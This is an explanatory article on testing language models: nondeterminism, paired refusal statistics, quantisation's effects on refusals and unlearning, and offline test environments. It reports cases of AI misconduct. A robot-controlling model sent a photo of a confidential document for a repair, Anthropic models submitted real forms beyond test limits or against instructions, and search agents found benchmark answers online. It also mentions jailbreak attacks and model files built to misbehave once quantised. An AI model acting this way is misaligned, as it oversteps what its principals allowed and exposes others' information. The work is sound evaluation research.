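BF16, a 16-bit number format that many models use, can represent 1 and about 1.0078 but nothing in between. Yuan and colleagues give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds down to 1, and the same happens when it then adds 0.0027. In FP32, a 32-bit format with much finer steps, both orders give the same total.

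The order of addition depends on how the GPU divides up its work, which depends on the batch size, the number of prompts it is processing together. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with four numbers. With one prompt in the batch, the GPU may split the sum between two of its processors to keep both busy, and calculate $(a+b)+(c+d)$. With four prompts, there is enough work to give each processor whole sums, so it calculates $((a+b)+c)+d$. The other prompts in the batch can therefore change the last digits of a result even though they have nothing to do with its content.

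The change is usually far too small to affect which token the model chooses, but it matters when two tokens are almost equally likely. In one pair of runs that Yuan and colleagues examined, the model wrote identical text up to a point. In the first run, it then gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the second, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it chose "have" instead. Every later token builds on that choice, so the two answers can end up quite different.

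Researchers disagree about the cause of the unpredictability. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to the many threads that a GPU runs in parallel, whose timing can change the order of addition. Thinking Machines Lab quotes this explanation and argues that it is mostly wrong for language models. When its researchers multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, they got identical bits each time, even though the GPU was running many threads. They say that computing a token normally involves no step whose result depends on which thread finishes first. They attribute the variation to the load on the server, because other people's requests determine the batch size. The matrix test supports this account, which also fits the results Yuan and colleagues got when they deliberately varied the batch size and the hardware.

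To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with a limit of 1,000 tokens per answer. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, so the first difference was harmless.

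Differences can also affect test scores. Yuan and colleagues ran four models on five benchmarks in 12 setups, covering every combination of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was the least stable. In BF16, its accuracy on AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the setups, or about three of the 30 problems. In FP32, the standard deviation was zero. On MATH500, which has 500 questions, the standard deviation in BF16 was only 1.04 points, even though more than 90% of the answers diverged somewhere, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Reasoning models were generally less stable than the others, probably because longer answers give more opportunities for a near-tie.

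Du and colleagues compared BF16 with FP16, another 16-bit format, on the same hardware, changing only the number format. Repeated runs within one format were identical, but between formats 49% to 100% of the answers differed, depending on the model and benchmark. When they examined 100 maths prompts on a small model, 59 answers diverged, and in 30 of those the top two tokens were exactly tied in BF16. How much such differences matter depends on the task. For Qwen2.5-3B, 19% of the maths answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. When the same model wrote code, only 26.2% of its answers were identical token for token, but 97.6% gave the same result when run.

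In *Two different runs give different answers*, a post on the forum of the inference program vLLM, a user reports accuracies of 0.823 and 0.236 from two runs of the same model at temperature zero, both on A100 GPUs. Someone correctly replied that vLLM doesn't guarantee repeatable results by default, but this gap of almost 59 percentage points is far larger than any that Yuan and colleagues found. The user's code left the number format and the number of GPUs to be set at each run, so these may have differed. Even if they did, a fault in the prompts or the scoring seems a more likely cause than rounding.

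### Making a run repeatable

Running a model locally removes other people's requests, but the batch size can still change as some of the tester's own prompts finish before others. The simplest solution is to run one prompt at a time on the same machine with the same software, though this is slow because most of the GPU sits idle. The tester should also turn off any feature that reuses work from earlier prompts, because it can change how the software divides up the calculation.

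The localLLM package runs models from the statistics language R. *Reproducible Output*, by the package's developers, states that running the same prompt twice under the default settings gives identical results, even with the function that handles several prompts in parallel. Thinking Machines Lab's findings are a good reason to check this claim with batches of different sizes.

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the kernels, the small programs that run on the GPU, so that they add numbers in the same order at every batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds with the new kernels and 26 seconds without them. LMSYS built these kernels into SGLang and reduced the average slowdown to 34%. In 50 trials of one test, the number of different outputs fell from 18 to one. When LMSYS announced the feature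 in September 2025, it worked only for models that use all their weights for every token, and on at most two GPUs, so it could not have run a model like Mistral Large 4.

Later work removes some of those limits. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes kernels that give bit-identical results however many GPUs share the model. CoRun, a system by Zhao and colleagues, keeps the ordinary fast kernels and controls the batch instead. It processes each new prompt separately, then fills any empty places in the batch with dummy entries while generating answers, to keep the batch size constant. They report that fixed-order kernels can cut a server's output in tokens per second by up to 74%, and that CoRun's output is 15% to 324% higher than with those kernels. They tested it on models with hundreds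 of billions of parameters, including DeepSeek-V3.

The slowdown is a bigger problem for companies than for testers. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request for repeatable output can force a whole batch onto the slower kernels and reduce its speed by 56%. On a public server, this slows down every other customer in the batch, whereas a tester who wants all the answers to be repeatable only has to wait longer.

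Higher precision is another option. In experiments by Yuan and colleagues, FP32 removed nearly all the differences, but it doubles the memory and running time. A model with 70 billion parameters would need 280 GB for its weights alone. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the weights at 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged. Du and colleagues use FP32 only for the last step of the calculation, and only when the top two tokens are nearly tied. On one type of GPU, this raised the share of identical answers by 22 to 36 percentage points and added less than 4% to the running time. The benefit disappeared with eight or more prompts in a batch.

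If the temperature is above zero, the model picks tokens partly at random, so the tester has to control the random numbers too. Setting a single seed (the random-number generator's starting value) for the whole program may not be enough, because a prompt can receive different random numbers when its place in the batch changes. SGLang's repeatable mode lets the tester give each request its own seed, and CoRun ties the random numbers to the request.

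Even these methods mostly ensure repeatability within one setup. Zhao and colleagues state that CoRun's guarantee does not cover changes in hardware, kernel version, number format or GPU count. If a tester shares the weights, the prompts and a full record of the settings, a colleague with a different GPU may still get different text.

A repeatable answer may also be unusual. A setup that always writes "New York City" would look stable, although only eight of Thinking Machines Lab's 1,000 ordinary runs chose those words. Exact repeatability is most useful for finding the cause of a change, such as a new software version or an edit to the weights. Several runs with random sampling are better for estimating how often a model does something. Yuan and colleagues recommend that approach, with averages and error bars, when the tester has the resources for it. They suggest FP32 for anyone who has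 to rely on a single run at temperature zero.

### Telling a real change from noise

In an invented example, a tester gives a model 500 dangerous requests, changes one setting and gives it the same 500 again. The model refuses 480 the first time and 460 the second, so its refusal rate falls from 96% to 92%. The tester wants to know how precisely 500 requests can measure that drop of 4 percentage points.

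If the two runs had used different prompts, the 95% margin of error would be

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.96 \times 0.04}{500} + \frac{0.92 \times 0.08}{500}} \approx 0.029,$$

or 2.9 points either way. The true drop could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 7 points. But the prompts were the same, so the tester can compare the two answers to each one:

| | Refused after the change | Answered after the change |
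|---|---|---|
| Refused before the change | 456 | 24 |
| Answered before the change | 4 | 16 |

Only 28 prompts changed, 24 from refusal to answer and 4 the other way. The margin for this paired comparison is

$$1.96 \times \frac{\sqrt{24 + 4 - (24-4)^2/500}}{500} \approx 0.020,$$

or 2.0 points, which puts the drop between about 2 and 6 points. Pairing helps because some requests are much more likely to draw a refusal than others. With separate sets of prompts, one set might happen to contain more of the difficult ones. With the same set, that can't happen.

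Both methods detect a drop in this example, but pairing can also detect a smaller one. Suppose refusals had fallen only from 480 to 470, with 14 prompts changing to an answer and 4 to a refusal. The margin of error on this 2-point drop is 2.7 points if the samples are treated as separate, so the result would be compatible with no change. Pairing reduces the margin to 1.7 points, which the drop slightly exceeds.

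McNemar's test, which Du and colleagues use in their study of number formats, leaves out the prompts whose results didn't change and checks whether the others split evenly. If the new setting had no tendency to push answers either way, a split at least as uneven as 24 to 4 would occur about twice in 10,000 tries.

A clear result still doesn't prove that the setting caused it. If the batch size also changed, rounding might have flipped some answers. The tester can check by rerunning the original setup with different batch sizes and counting how many refusals change.

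Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, tested three small models under different batch conditions and used a program to label the answers. A manual review of 63 apparent changes found that only 17 were real. Most of the others were labeling errors, such as counting two differently worded refusals as a change. Kadadekar estimates that about 0.16% of answers really changed, or roughly one in 500 prompts, but the estimate is not very firm because only one person did the review. In a second study, of 15 models, the rate ranged from zero to 2.39%, which would be about 12 prompts in 500. Batching alone would be hard to accept as the explanation for the 28 changes in the invented example, but it could explain a drop of two or three refusals.

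Kadadekar also reran 55 prompts whose labels had seemed to depend on the batch. With standard vLLM, 22 of the labels changed, but none did with vLLM's batch-invariant mode, which uses fixed-order kernels. A tester can therefore use such a mode to rule out batching as the cause of a changed label.

He found no consistent direction across models. The three small models leaned towards answering dangerous requests, while the 15-model study recorded 159 changes towards refusal and 81 towards compliance. The noise may favour one direction for a particular model, so a tester shouldn't assume it will cancel out, and should do the repeat run with the model under test.

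When the model samples at random, the tester needs several answers to each prompt. The tester can then work out each prompt's refusal rate in both setups, subtract one rate from the other, and calculate the margin of error as $1.96 \times s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of those differences and $n$ is the number of prompts. Ten answers to each of 500 prompts still count as 500 prompts, not 5,000, because answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other. The same applies to rewordings of one request, so if the 500 prompts are 50 requests in ten versions each, the tester should first average over the versions of each request and then use $n = 50$.

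## Testing under tight memory, precision, time and power

People often run a slightly different model at home from the one its developer tested in a data centre. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, points out that chat models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies. Third parties often make these copies with a single command, and most people check only that the copies are still capable. A small device may also shorten the context, cut off long answers and slow down as it heats up. A local tester can impose these limits one by one and measure how each affects the model's behaviour.

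### Tightening one limit at a time

The test needs a baseline with ample memory, precision, time and power. The tester then tightens one limit in several steps and gives the model the same prompts at each step, which allows a paired comparison with the baseline. The steps below are only examples.

| Limit | Baseline | Possible steps | What might also change by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per weight | 16 | 8, 4, 3, 2 | The chat template or software that comes with the smaller file |
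| Context length | Longer than any prompt in the test | One half, one quarter, one eighth | Which part of the text the software drops |
| Reasoning tokens | Enough for nearly every answer to finish | 8,000, 2,000, 500 | The room left for the final answer |
| Time | No deadline | 60, 20 and 5 seconds | The temperature of the device |
| Heat | A cool device that rests between prompts | 10, 20 and 30 minutes of continuous use | The device's power-saving mode |
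| Battery | Mains power | 50%, 20%, 5% | Speed, and anything the prompt mentions about the battery |

Capability and safety need separate scores because one can fall without the other. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 45 quantised copies of six small models with their originals. In nine copies, text quality stayed within 2 percentage points of the original or improved, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. A tester who checked only text quality would probably have approved all nine.

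The kind of safety test also matters. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose refusals someone had deliberately removed. It got 73.9% on a multiple-choice safety test, the same as the original, but human raters judged only 59% of its answers to open questions safe, against 91% for the original. The altered model could still pick the safe option from a list, so only the open questions revealed the damage.

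A safety test should also include harmless requests that sound dangerous, because otherwise a copy that refused everything would look safest. It should put unintelligible answers in their own category.

Finally, the tester needs a control, which is a change to the model that should make no difference. Kaya used 8-bit copies as the control. They predicted ordinary text almost exactly as well as the originals, yet in one test only 7% to 35% of their replies matched the originals token for token, and the safety label changed on 3% to 10% of prompts. The labels changed in both directions, so the overall rate of harmful answers moved by no more than 1.2 points. These changes were mostly noise, so a tester who counted each one as damage would have overstated the harm done by 8-bit quantisation.

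Averages can hide effects too. Kaya found no significant effect of 4-bit quantisation when he pooled three models in that test, although one of the three had clearly changed. Averaging over 8, 4 and 2 bits could also hide a sudden failure at 2 bits, so the tester should report the result at each bit width.

### What rounding does to a weight

Quantisation replaces each weight with the nearest of a small set of values. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, give the formula for a simple version, which works on one block of weights at a time:

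$$Q(w) = \Delta \times \text{round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max |w|}{2^{N-1}},$$

where $N$ is the number of bits and $\Delta$ is the distance between neighbouring values. If the largest weight in a block is 0.8, 4 bits give steps of 0.1. A weight of 0.43 becomes 0.4, and so does a weight of 0.44. If later training had raised the weight from 0.43 to 0.44, the 4-bit copy would lose that change completely. With 8 bits the steps are 0.00625, so the two weights become 0.43125 and 0.4375 and remain different.

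This could matter for safety because developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests late in its training. Unlearning, which is further training to remove particular knowledge, also comes late. If either process changes the weights only slightly, rounding might undo it and leave the older abilities in place.

However, rounding doesn't erase every small change. A weight that rises from 0.44 to 0.46 jumps from 0.4 to 0.5 in the 4-bit copy. If training adds 0.01 to each of many weights spread evenly between the steps, about one in ten will cross a rounding boundary and jump by 0.1, and the rest will stay the same. The average change is still 0.01. Behaviour that depends on many weights together may therefore survive rounding, especially if training moved them a long way.

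### Knowledge that comes back

Zhang and colleagues found that quantisation can reverse most of the effect of unlearning, in which a trained model is changed to remove specific knowledge. They applied several unlearning methods to models trained on BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels, then measured how much of the text the models could still reproduce or answer questions about. With methods that tried to protect the model's other abilities, the models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget when run at full precision, and 83% after 4-bit quantisation.

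Before unlearning, the model's continuations of passages from the Harry Potter novels scored 99.8 out of 100 for overlap with the real text. One unlearning method reduced the score to 13.0. An 8-bit copy of the unlearned model scored 12.4, but a 4-bit copy scored 75.6. When a comparison model trained without the novels was quantised, its score went from 14.3 to 13.6. Quantisation therefore brought back recall of the novels that the unlearning had hidden, rather than making models better at reciting them in general.

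The paper's explanation is that unlearning methods use very small training steps to avoid damaging the rest of the model, so most of the changed weights round to the values they would have had without unlearning. Larger steps in selected parts of the model helped, and the same method then scored 16.6 at full precision and 16.4 at 4 bits. But the larger steps had side effects. With another unlearning method, the model's score on a test of factual questions fell from 6.7 to zero.

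The study dates from 2024, and newer unlearning methods may hold up better. It is still a good reason to test a quantised version of a model before accepting its developer's claim to have removed dangerous knowledge.

### Refusals after quantisation

The evidence on refusals is more mixed. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models with an attack that varies the sampling settings to weaken refusals. At temperature 0.95, the attack succeeded against Llama-2-7B-Chat 29.8% of the time before quantisation and 37.1% of the time after the model was reduced to 4 bits with AWQ, a common method designed to protect the most influential weights. For Gemma-7B-Instruct, the rate rose from 9.4% to 15.2%. The paper also reports a much larger rise for Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 0.3% to 42.4%, but most of that gap arises because only the 42.4% was measured under this attack.

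In a separate comparison of precisions, Chen and colleagues recorded success rates on Llama of 10.5% at 8 bits, 17.4% at 4 bits, 29.5% at 3 bits and 38.6% at 2 bits. The largest increase was from 4 bits to 3.

Some quantisation methods also train the model a little on example conversations, and the choice of examples can matter more than the rounding. With one such method, AQLM, attacks on the 4-bit Llama succeeded 18.5% of the time when the examples were ten ordinary conversations and 77.4% when they were ten harmful ones. A tester who downloads a ready-made 4-bit file should therefore try to find out what data its maker used.

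Kharinaev and colleagues found almost no harm at 4 bits in their human ratings. Five linguists rated answers from Llama 3.1 8B to 1,067 questions:

| Version | Safe | Unsafe | Ambiguous | Garbled or repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 90.6% | 7.4% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| 4-bit, QUIK method | 90.8% | 7.8% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| 2-bit, QUIP# method | 78.8% | 13.5% | 1.4% | 6.3% |

At 2-bit precision, the share of safe answers fell by 11.8 points, and nonsensical answers accounted for nearly half of that drop. A scoring system with only "safe" and "unsafe" labels would have been misleading, because neither label fits a nonsensical answer.

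When a judge model scored the answers, QUIK was the safest of three 4-bit methods on Llama but the least safe on Mistral 7B, where it reduced the share of safe answers from 84.8% to 76.4%.

Kadadekar found large differences between file types. Seven of his 11 copies made with AWQ or GPTQ, another common 4-bit method, lost refusals without losing quality. The worst was a GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, whose refusal rate fell by 68 points. The size of these losses depends partly on how one counts refusals. When a judge model was used to count them, the largest change in any GPTQ copy was 51 points. In contrast, the judged refusal rate changed by at most 2.7 points in copies that used Q4_K_M, a popular 4-bit format for running models on laptops. The largest change was 8.2 points for the 3-bit format and 16.4 for the 2-bit one.

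Kaya's study from November 2026 helps explain why such results disagree. He tested three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters and found two significant changes, in opposite directions. Qwen2.5-3B became easier to push into harmful answers. When Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, the judge model found harmful content in 18.0% of the original's continuations and 24.2% of the 4-bit copy's. His own labels gave a larger increase of 19.4 points, but with a margin of error from 6 to 33. Llama-3.2-3B became less compliant with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get round refusals. It carried out 45.0% of them before quantisation and 34.8% after. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change.

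He then tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect. He calculated the rounding error in each weight, shuffled the errors or replaced them with random numbers of similar size, and added the results to the original weights. Across six versions, the average change was close to zero for both models, although individual versions of Llama ranged from 7.3 points less compliant to 6.5 points more. Reversing the sign of the real error appeared to reverse the effect, and doubling the error made it larger. The particular pattern of rounding errors therefore determined the direction of the change, so two 4-bit copies of the same model can behave differently.

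Kadadekar and Kaya both made AWQ copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. Kadadekar's copy refused plain harmful requests 22.7 points less often than the original, while Kaya's complied with jailbreaks about as often as the original. They used different prompts and software, so both results could be right. Both found that Q4_K_M had little effect on refusals. Kaya found no significant change in the two models he tested with it, but he warns that nothing he measured predicts which copies will change.

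Half of the real rounding error was enough to lower Llama's compliance by 5.8 points. The model's ability to predict ordinary text hardly changed, so a quality check would probably have missed the drop.

Quantisation need not make a model less safe. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites earlier work in which moderate 4-bit quantisation sometimes preserved or improved trustworthiness. When quantisation does make a model less safe, developers can repair some of the damage. Chen and colleagues retrained selected weights in a 4-bit Llama and cut its attack success rate to 1.8%. *Q-realign* (2026) describes a method that uses the quantisation step itself to restore safety lost in earlier fine-tuning. The method takes up to 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card for a 7-billion-parameter model. But someone can also deliberately prepare a file that behaves well at full precision and misbehaves only once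 a user quantises it. Testers should therefore examine both the exact file that people will run and the original.

### Less context and less room to reason

A device with just enough memory for the weights may have little left for the conversation. Llama 3.1 8B needs about 131,000 bytes of attention cache per token at 16 bits, so one spare gigabyte holds roughly 7,600 tokens. When a conversation grows longer than that, the software has to stop or drop some of the text, and many programs drop the oldest.

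The oldest text in a model's input often includes the rules. Suppose an agent's instructions begin with an order never to delete files, and the software drops that line after an hour of work. If the agent then deletes a file, it may appear to have disobeyed under pressure, even though the order was no longer in its input. To check for this, the tester should save the exact tokens the model received before each action, then repeat the run with the same shortened text and the order restored. If the agent now obeys, the missing text was the problem. Running the full conversation with a longer context helps to distinguish lost instructions from a general difficulty with long texts.

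When a test limits how long a model can reason, reporting unfinished answers separately from wrong ones lets a tester distinguish a model that ran out of room from one that started making mistakes. In a hypothetical example, a model solves 80 of 100 problems with no limit on its reasoning. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, it solves 50, gets 10 wrong and leaves 40 unfinished. Its score has fallen by 30 points, but it got 83% of the finished problems right. Those were probably the easier ones, so this doesn't prove that its reasoning was as good as before.

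A short limit on reply length can also make a model look safer than it is. Kaya stopped every reply after 128 tokens, and 85% of the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B's replies in the forced-start test reached that limit. Many opened with something like a refusal and were cut off at about the point where they began to comply. The judge model tended to count a reply as harmful only if the harmful content had already appeared, while Kaya also counted replies that had clearly begun to provide it. The judge and Kaya disagreed on 27.9% of the truncated replies and 12.9% of the complete ones. When Kaya repeated part of the test with a limit three times as long, Qwen still shifted towards harmful answers.

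A tester should also distinguish between telling a model to be brief and cutting it off. A model told about a limit can plan a shorter answer. If the software instead stops it at 500 tokens without warning, the output may end before the model reaches its conclusion or refuses.

### Phones, heat and batteries

To write one token, a phone usually has to read nearly all of a model's weights from memory. This sets an upper limit on its speed:

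$$\text{tokens per second} \leq \frac{\text{memory bandwidth}}{\text{size of the weights}}.$$

A model with 3 billion parameters takes 1.5 GB at 4 bits. If a phone can read 50 GB a second, it can generate at most about 33 tokens a second. At 16 bits the weights take 6 GB and the limit is about 8 tokens a second. Quantisation therefore changes speed as well as precision, and under a strict deadline the 4-bit copy may beat the original simply because it finishes more answers. Testers can avoid this confusion by first comparing the two without a deadline.

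Few phones have a fan. When the chip gets too hot, the phone slows it down, so a one-minute test may show a speed the phone cannot sustain. For example, if a phone generates 30 tokens a second when cool and 15 after ten minutes of continuous use, it can generate 600 tokens within a 20-second deadline at first but only 300 later. A model that needs 450 tokens to reach its answer would pass early in the test and fail later.

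Slowing the chip does not alter the weights, so without a deadline the hot phone should normally write the same answer as the cool one, only later. The tester can check this by running the model on a cool phone with a limit of 300 tokens, which should reproduce the failures. If it doesn't, the app may have done something else when the phone got hot, such as switching to a smaller model or a different processor.

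A fair test on a phone starts at the same temperature each time and continues until the speed settles, perhaps for 20 or 30 minutes. The phone should be in flight mode so that the app cannot send difficult questions to a server. The tester should record speed and temperature throughout, and shuffle the prompts. If all the dangerous requests came last, the phone would answer them when it was hottest, and the tester could mistake an effect of heat for an effect of the subject matter.

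Energy use is power multiplied by time. A phone that draws 5 watts for the 20 seconds it takes to answer uses 100 joules. A 15 watt-hour battery holds 54,000 joules, enough for 540 such answers if the phone did nothing else. A low battery may trigger a power-saving mode that slows the chip, but the model has no information about the battery unless the app or a tool supplies it. A battery test on a phone is therefore usually a speed test, unlike a test in which the model can read the battery level and react to it.

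### A robot that could not recharge

In October 2025 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models in practical jobs, published *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025). The experiment put language models in charge of a small wheeled robot with a camera, a map and a charging dock, and let them read the battery level. The robot had to find packages, work out which one contained butter, bring it to someone and wait until they had taken it. Each model attempted each of six tasks five times.

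The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40% of the tasks on average. Claude Opus 4.1 completed 37%, GPT-5 30% and Llama 4 Maverick 7%. Three people who steered the robot using a web page averaged 95%. The models date from 2025, and five attempts per task is a small sample. The robot also started every run with enough battery, so the scores don't measure how models behave when power is short.

In a separate, informal test, the researchers let the battery run down, led the model to believe the charger was broken, and asked it to do something improper in exchange for a repair. One request was for a picture of a laptop screen showing a confidential document about staff losing their jobs. Claude Opus 4.1 sent the picture. GPT-5 declined to share what was on the screen but, when asked, described exactly where the laptop was.

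Sharrock and colleagues do not report how the models responded to the same requests with a full battery and a working charger, so the test can't show that the low battery made any difference. They also suggest that Claude may not have understood that the document was confidential. Claude's message described the screen as "what looks like an email inbox", which supports this.

The best-known episode happened by accident during early development, when the battery was running out, the dock malfunctioned, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 kept failing to dock. The model wrote pages of increasingly strange text, including mock therapy notes, a musical about docking and a claim that the system had become conscious. The researchers could not reproduce this with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 only used more capital letters and emojis after each failed attempt.

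The cause of the outburst is unclear. In the log, the same instruction to dock appears more than 20 times, followed each time by the same error and a battery reading of 19%. Language models sometimes drift into odd text when their input becomes very repetitive, whatever the subject. The output also borrowed from fiction, including a famous line from the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The episode is poor evidence that the model feared losing power, but it does show that an agent can produce useless text when it should be asking for help, which matters in a robot.

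### Lost ability or changed conduct

A model that breaks a rule under stress may have lost the ability to follow it. It may have missed the rule, misread the picture or run out of tokens before it could refuse. A stress test therefore does not necessarily reveal a model's true character, though people sometimes treat it that way. An apparent improvement can also mislead. Kaya's 4-bit Llama complied with fewer jailbreaks, but it also refused harmless requests written in the same style more often, by 5.7 points, so it had not become better at recognising harm.

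The tester should first check the model's ability. Under the same limits, the tester can ask it to state the rule, say whether the document is confidential and carry out a harmless task of similar difficulty. If the model fails, its misconduct is weak evidence about its goals. The tester can then restore the resource and repeat the prompts to see whether the limit was the cause.

When the model can learn about a limit, such as a robot's low battery, the tester should test the effect of the shortage separately from the effect of being told about it. In one run, the tester can slow the robot down without mentioning power. In another, the tester can tell the model that the battery is almost empty when it has plenty of charge. If only the false report changes the model's behavior, the cause is the information in the prompt.

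The laptop test would need at least four versions, with the charger broken in all of them:

| | Nobody offers a repair | Someone offers a repair in exchange for the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Battery full | Does the model share the picture anyway? | Does the offer alone persuade it? |
| Battery low | Does the low battery alone change its answer? | Do the two together have an extra effect? |

Evidence of changed conduct would be strongest if the model correctly identified the document as confidential in all four versions but shared the picture only when the battery was low and a repair was on offer. Even then, the model might be acting out a familiar story about a desperate robot. Repeating the test with other scarce resources and plainer wording would help show how general the behaviour was.

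Five runs of each version would be too few. If the model shared the picture in one of five runs with a full battery and in three of five with a low one, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about half the time.

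## Replacing the internet with a local copy

When a tester disconnects an agent that normally uses the web, the agent loses access to its search engine, websites and software downloads. If the tester doesn't replace these, the test mostly measures how the agent handles error messages. Testers usually solve this by building a small substitute internet on their own machines.

Suppose an agent's task is to find a refundable train ticket to a conference, buy it and email the receipt to a colleague. The local copy of the internet needs pages about the conference, a search engine to find them, a ticket shop, a payment service and a mailbox. It also needs software, in case the agent needs a program for reading timetables, a believable date and a way to grade the outcome.

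### Building the substitute

The tester starts by saving a fixed collection of web pages and building a search engine for it. The agent then has one tool that takes a query and lists matching pages, and another that opens a page. A keyword engine such as BM25 ranks pages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. An embedding engine uses a second model to turn each page and each query into a list of numbers, then ranks pages by how close their numbers are to the query's. Its index takes up

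$$\text{bytes} = \text{pages} \times \text{numbers per page} \times \text{bytes per number}.$$

If each page is represented by 4,096 four-byte numbers, 100,000 pages need 1.6 GB and two billion need about 33,000 GB. A small collection fits on a laptop, so most of the work is choosing and checking the pages. If a task requires the refund rules but the page containing them is missing, the agent can't find them, and the grader will count this as the agent's error. Saved copies also tend to lose content that the original page loaded after it opened, such as prices and maps.

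An agent can't buy a ticket from a saved page, so testing purchases requires a working site with its own database. In *WebArena* (2023), Zhou, Xu and colleagues built a shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a content-management system that other researchers can run on their own servers, and wrote 812 tasks for them. The best GPT-4 agent they tried completed 14.4% of the tasks, compared with 78.2% for people. Open-source software makes such sites fairly quick to set up, but filling them with plausible products and users and writing a check for every task takes much longer. Purchases also change the database, so if the tester doesn't restore it before each run, tickets may be sold out because of earlier runs.

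A copy can break during a test. In one Anthropic evaluation on the live web, an unreleased model was supposed to fill in a practice version of a government form. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that when the practice version failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, the model submitted the real form. This happened several times in the same evaluation, according to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*. Without an internet connection, the model could not have reached the real form. The tester should still count runs with a broken copy separately, because they are poor evidence about the agent.

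Small differences between a copy and the original can matter too. In another Anthropic evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted several times because it expected one more confirmation page. A copy that included such a page would have hidden the mistake.

A simulated mailbox can be a local mail server that accepts every message but delivers none. A payment service can be a short program that keeps balances and records transfers. Simple versions of both are easy to build, but each realistic complication, such as a declined card, a duplicate charge or a bounced email, takes extra work. If payments always succeed, testers can't tell whether the agent would notice a failed one.

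A second language model can simulate online services, so testers don't have to write a program for each one. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox*, where a model read a description of each tool and made up its responses. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the agent failures found this way could have happened with real tools, so testers have to check by hand which failures are realistic.

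Coding agents constantly download packages, which are ready-made pieces of software. A local mirror keeps copies of them on the tester's machines. Copying the whole public registry of packages for the programming language Python takes tens of terabytes, but selected packages and everything they depend on may take only a few gigabytes. The agent will sometimes try to install a package that the mirror lacks, and some packages download more data when they first run, which fails offline. Testers should also avoid mirrors that fetch missing packages from the public registry on request, since these leave the test connected to the internet.

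The machine's clock and the date in the prompt should match the date of the newest saved pages. If those pages date from March and the clock shows November, an agent looking for next week's trains will find nothing. Changing the clock can cause puzzling faults, however. Web browsers reject security certificates that aren't valid on the date the clock shows, so a certificate the tester made in November won't work on a machine set to March.

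Finally, many benchmarks send free-text answers to a cloud model for grading, as *WebArena* did with some of its tasks. An offline tester can often check the outcome directly, for example by searching the ticket shop's database for the right booking. Direct checks can also give wrong results. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent that did nothing would pass 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Some of those requests were impossible, so the correct result was an unchanged database. Running a do-nothing agent first is a quick way to find this fault.

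For answers that need judgement, the tester can use a local model as the grader and compare its marks with human marks on a sample. If the grader accepts a share $s$ of the correct answers and rejects a share $c$ of the wrong ones, the true success rate $p$ follows from the observed rate $q$:

$$p = \frac{q + c - 1}{s + c - 1}.$$

Suppose the grader accepts 95% of correct answers and rejects 90% of wrong ones. An observed success rate of 50% then means a true rate of about 47%, but an observed 15% means only about 6%. Grading errors therefore distort the results most when few answers are right. The correction also assumes that the grader is equally accurate for every model, so the human sample should include answers from each model in the test.

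### What a fixed collection reveals

A frozen collection gives every model the same pages, whereas live search results change from day to day. Live search can also find the benchmark. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), at the data company Scale AI, named this problem in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. They ran search agents on three question sets, Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA and GPQA, and checked the logs to see which sites the agents had used. For about 3% of questions, the agents found the dataset and its correct answers on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data. Some agents acknowledged this in their written reasoning.

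When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. Those were only 3% of the questions, so the overall score would change by at most about half a percentage point, which is small for most comparisons but could decide a close ranking. Further experiments indicated that answers also leaked from other sources, so a tester who uses live search can't solve the problem by blocking one site.

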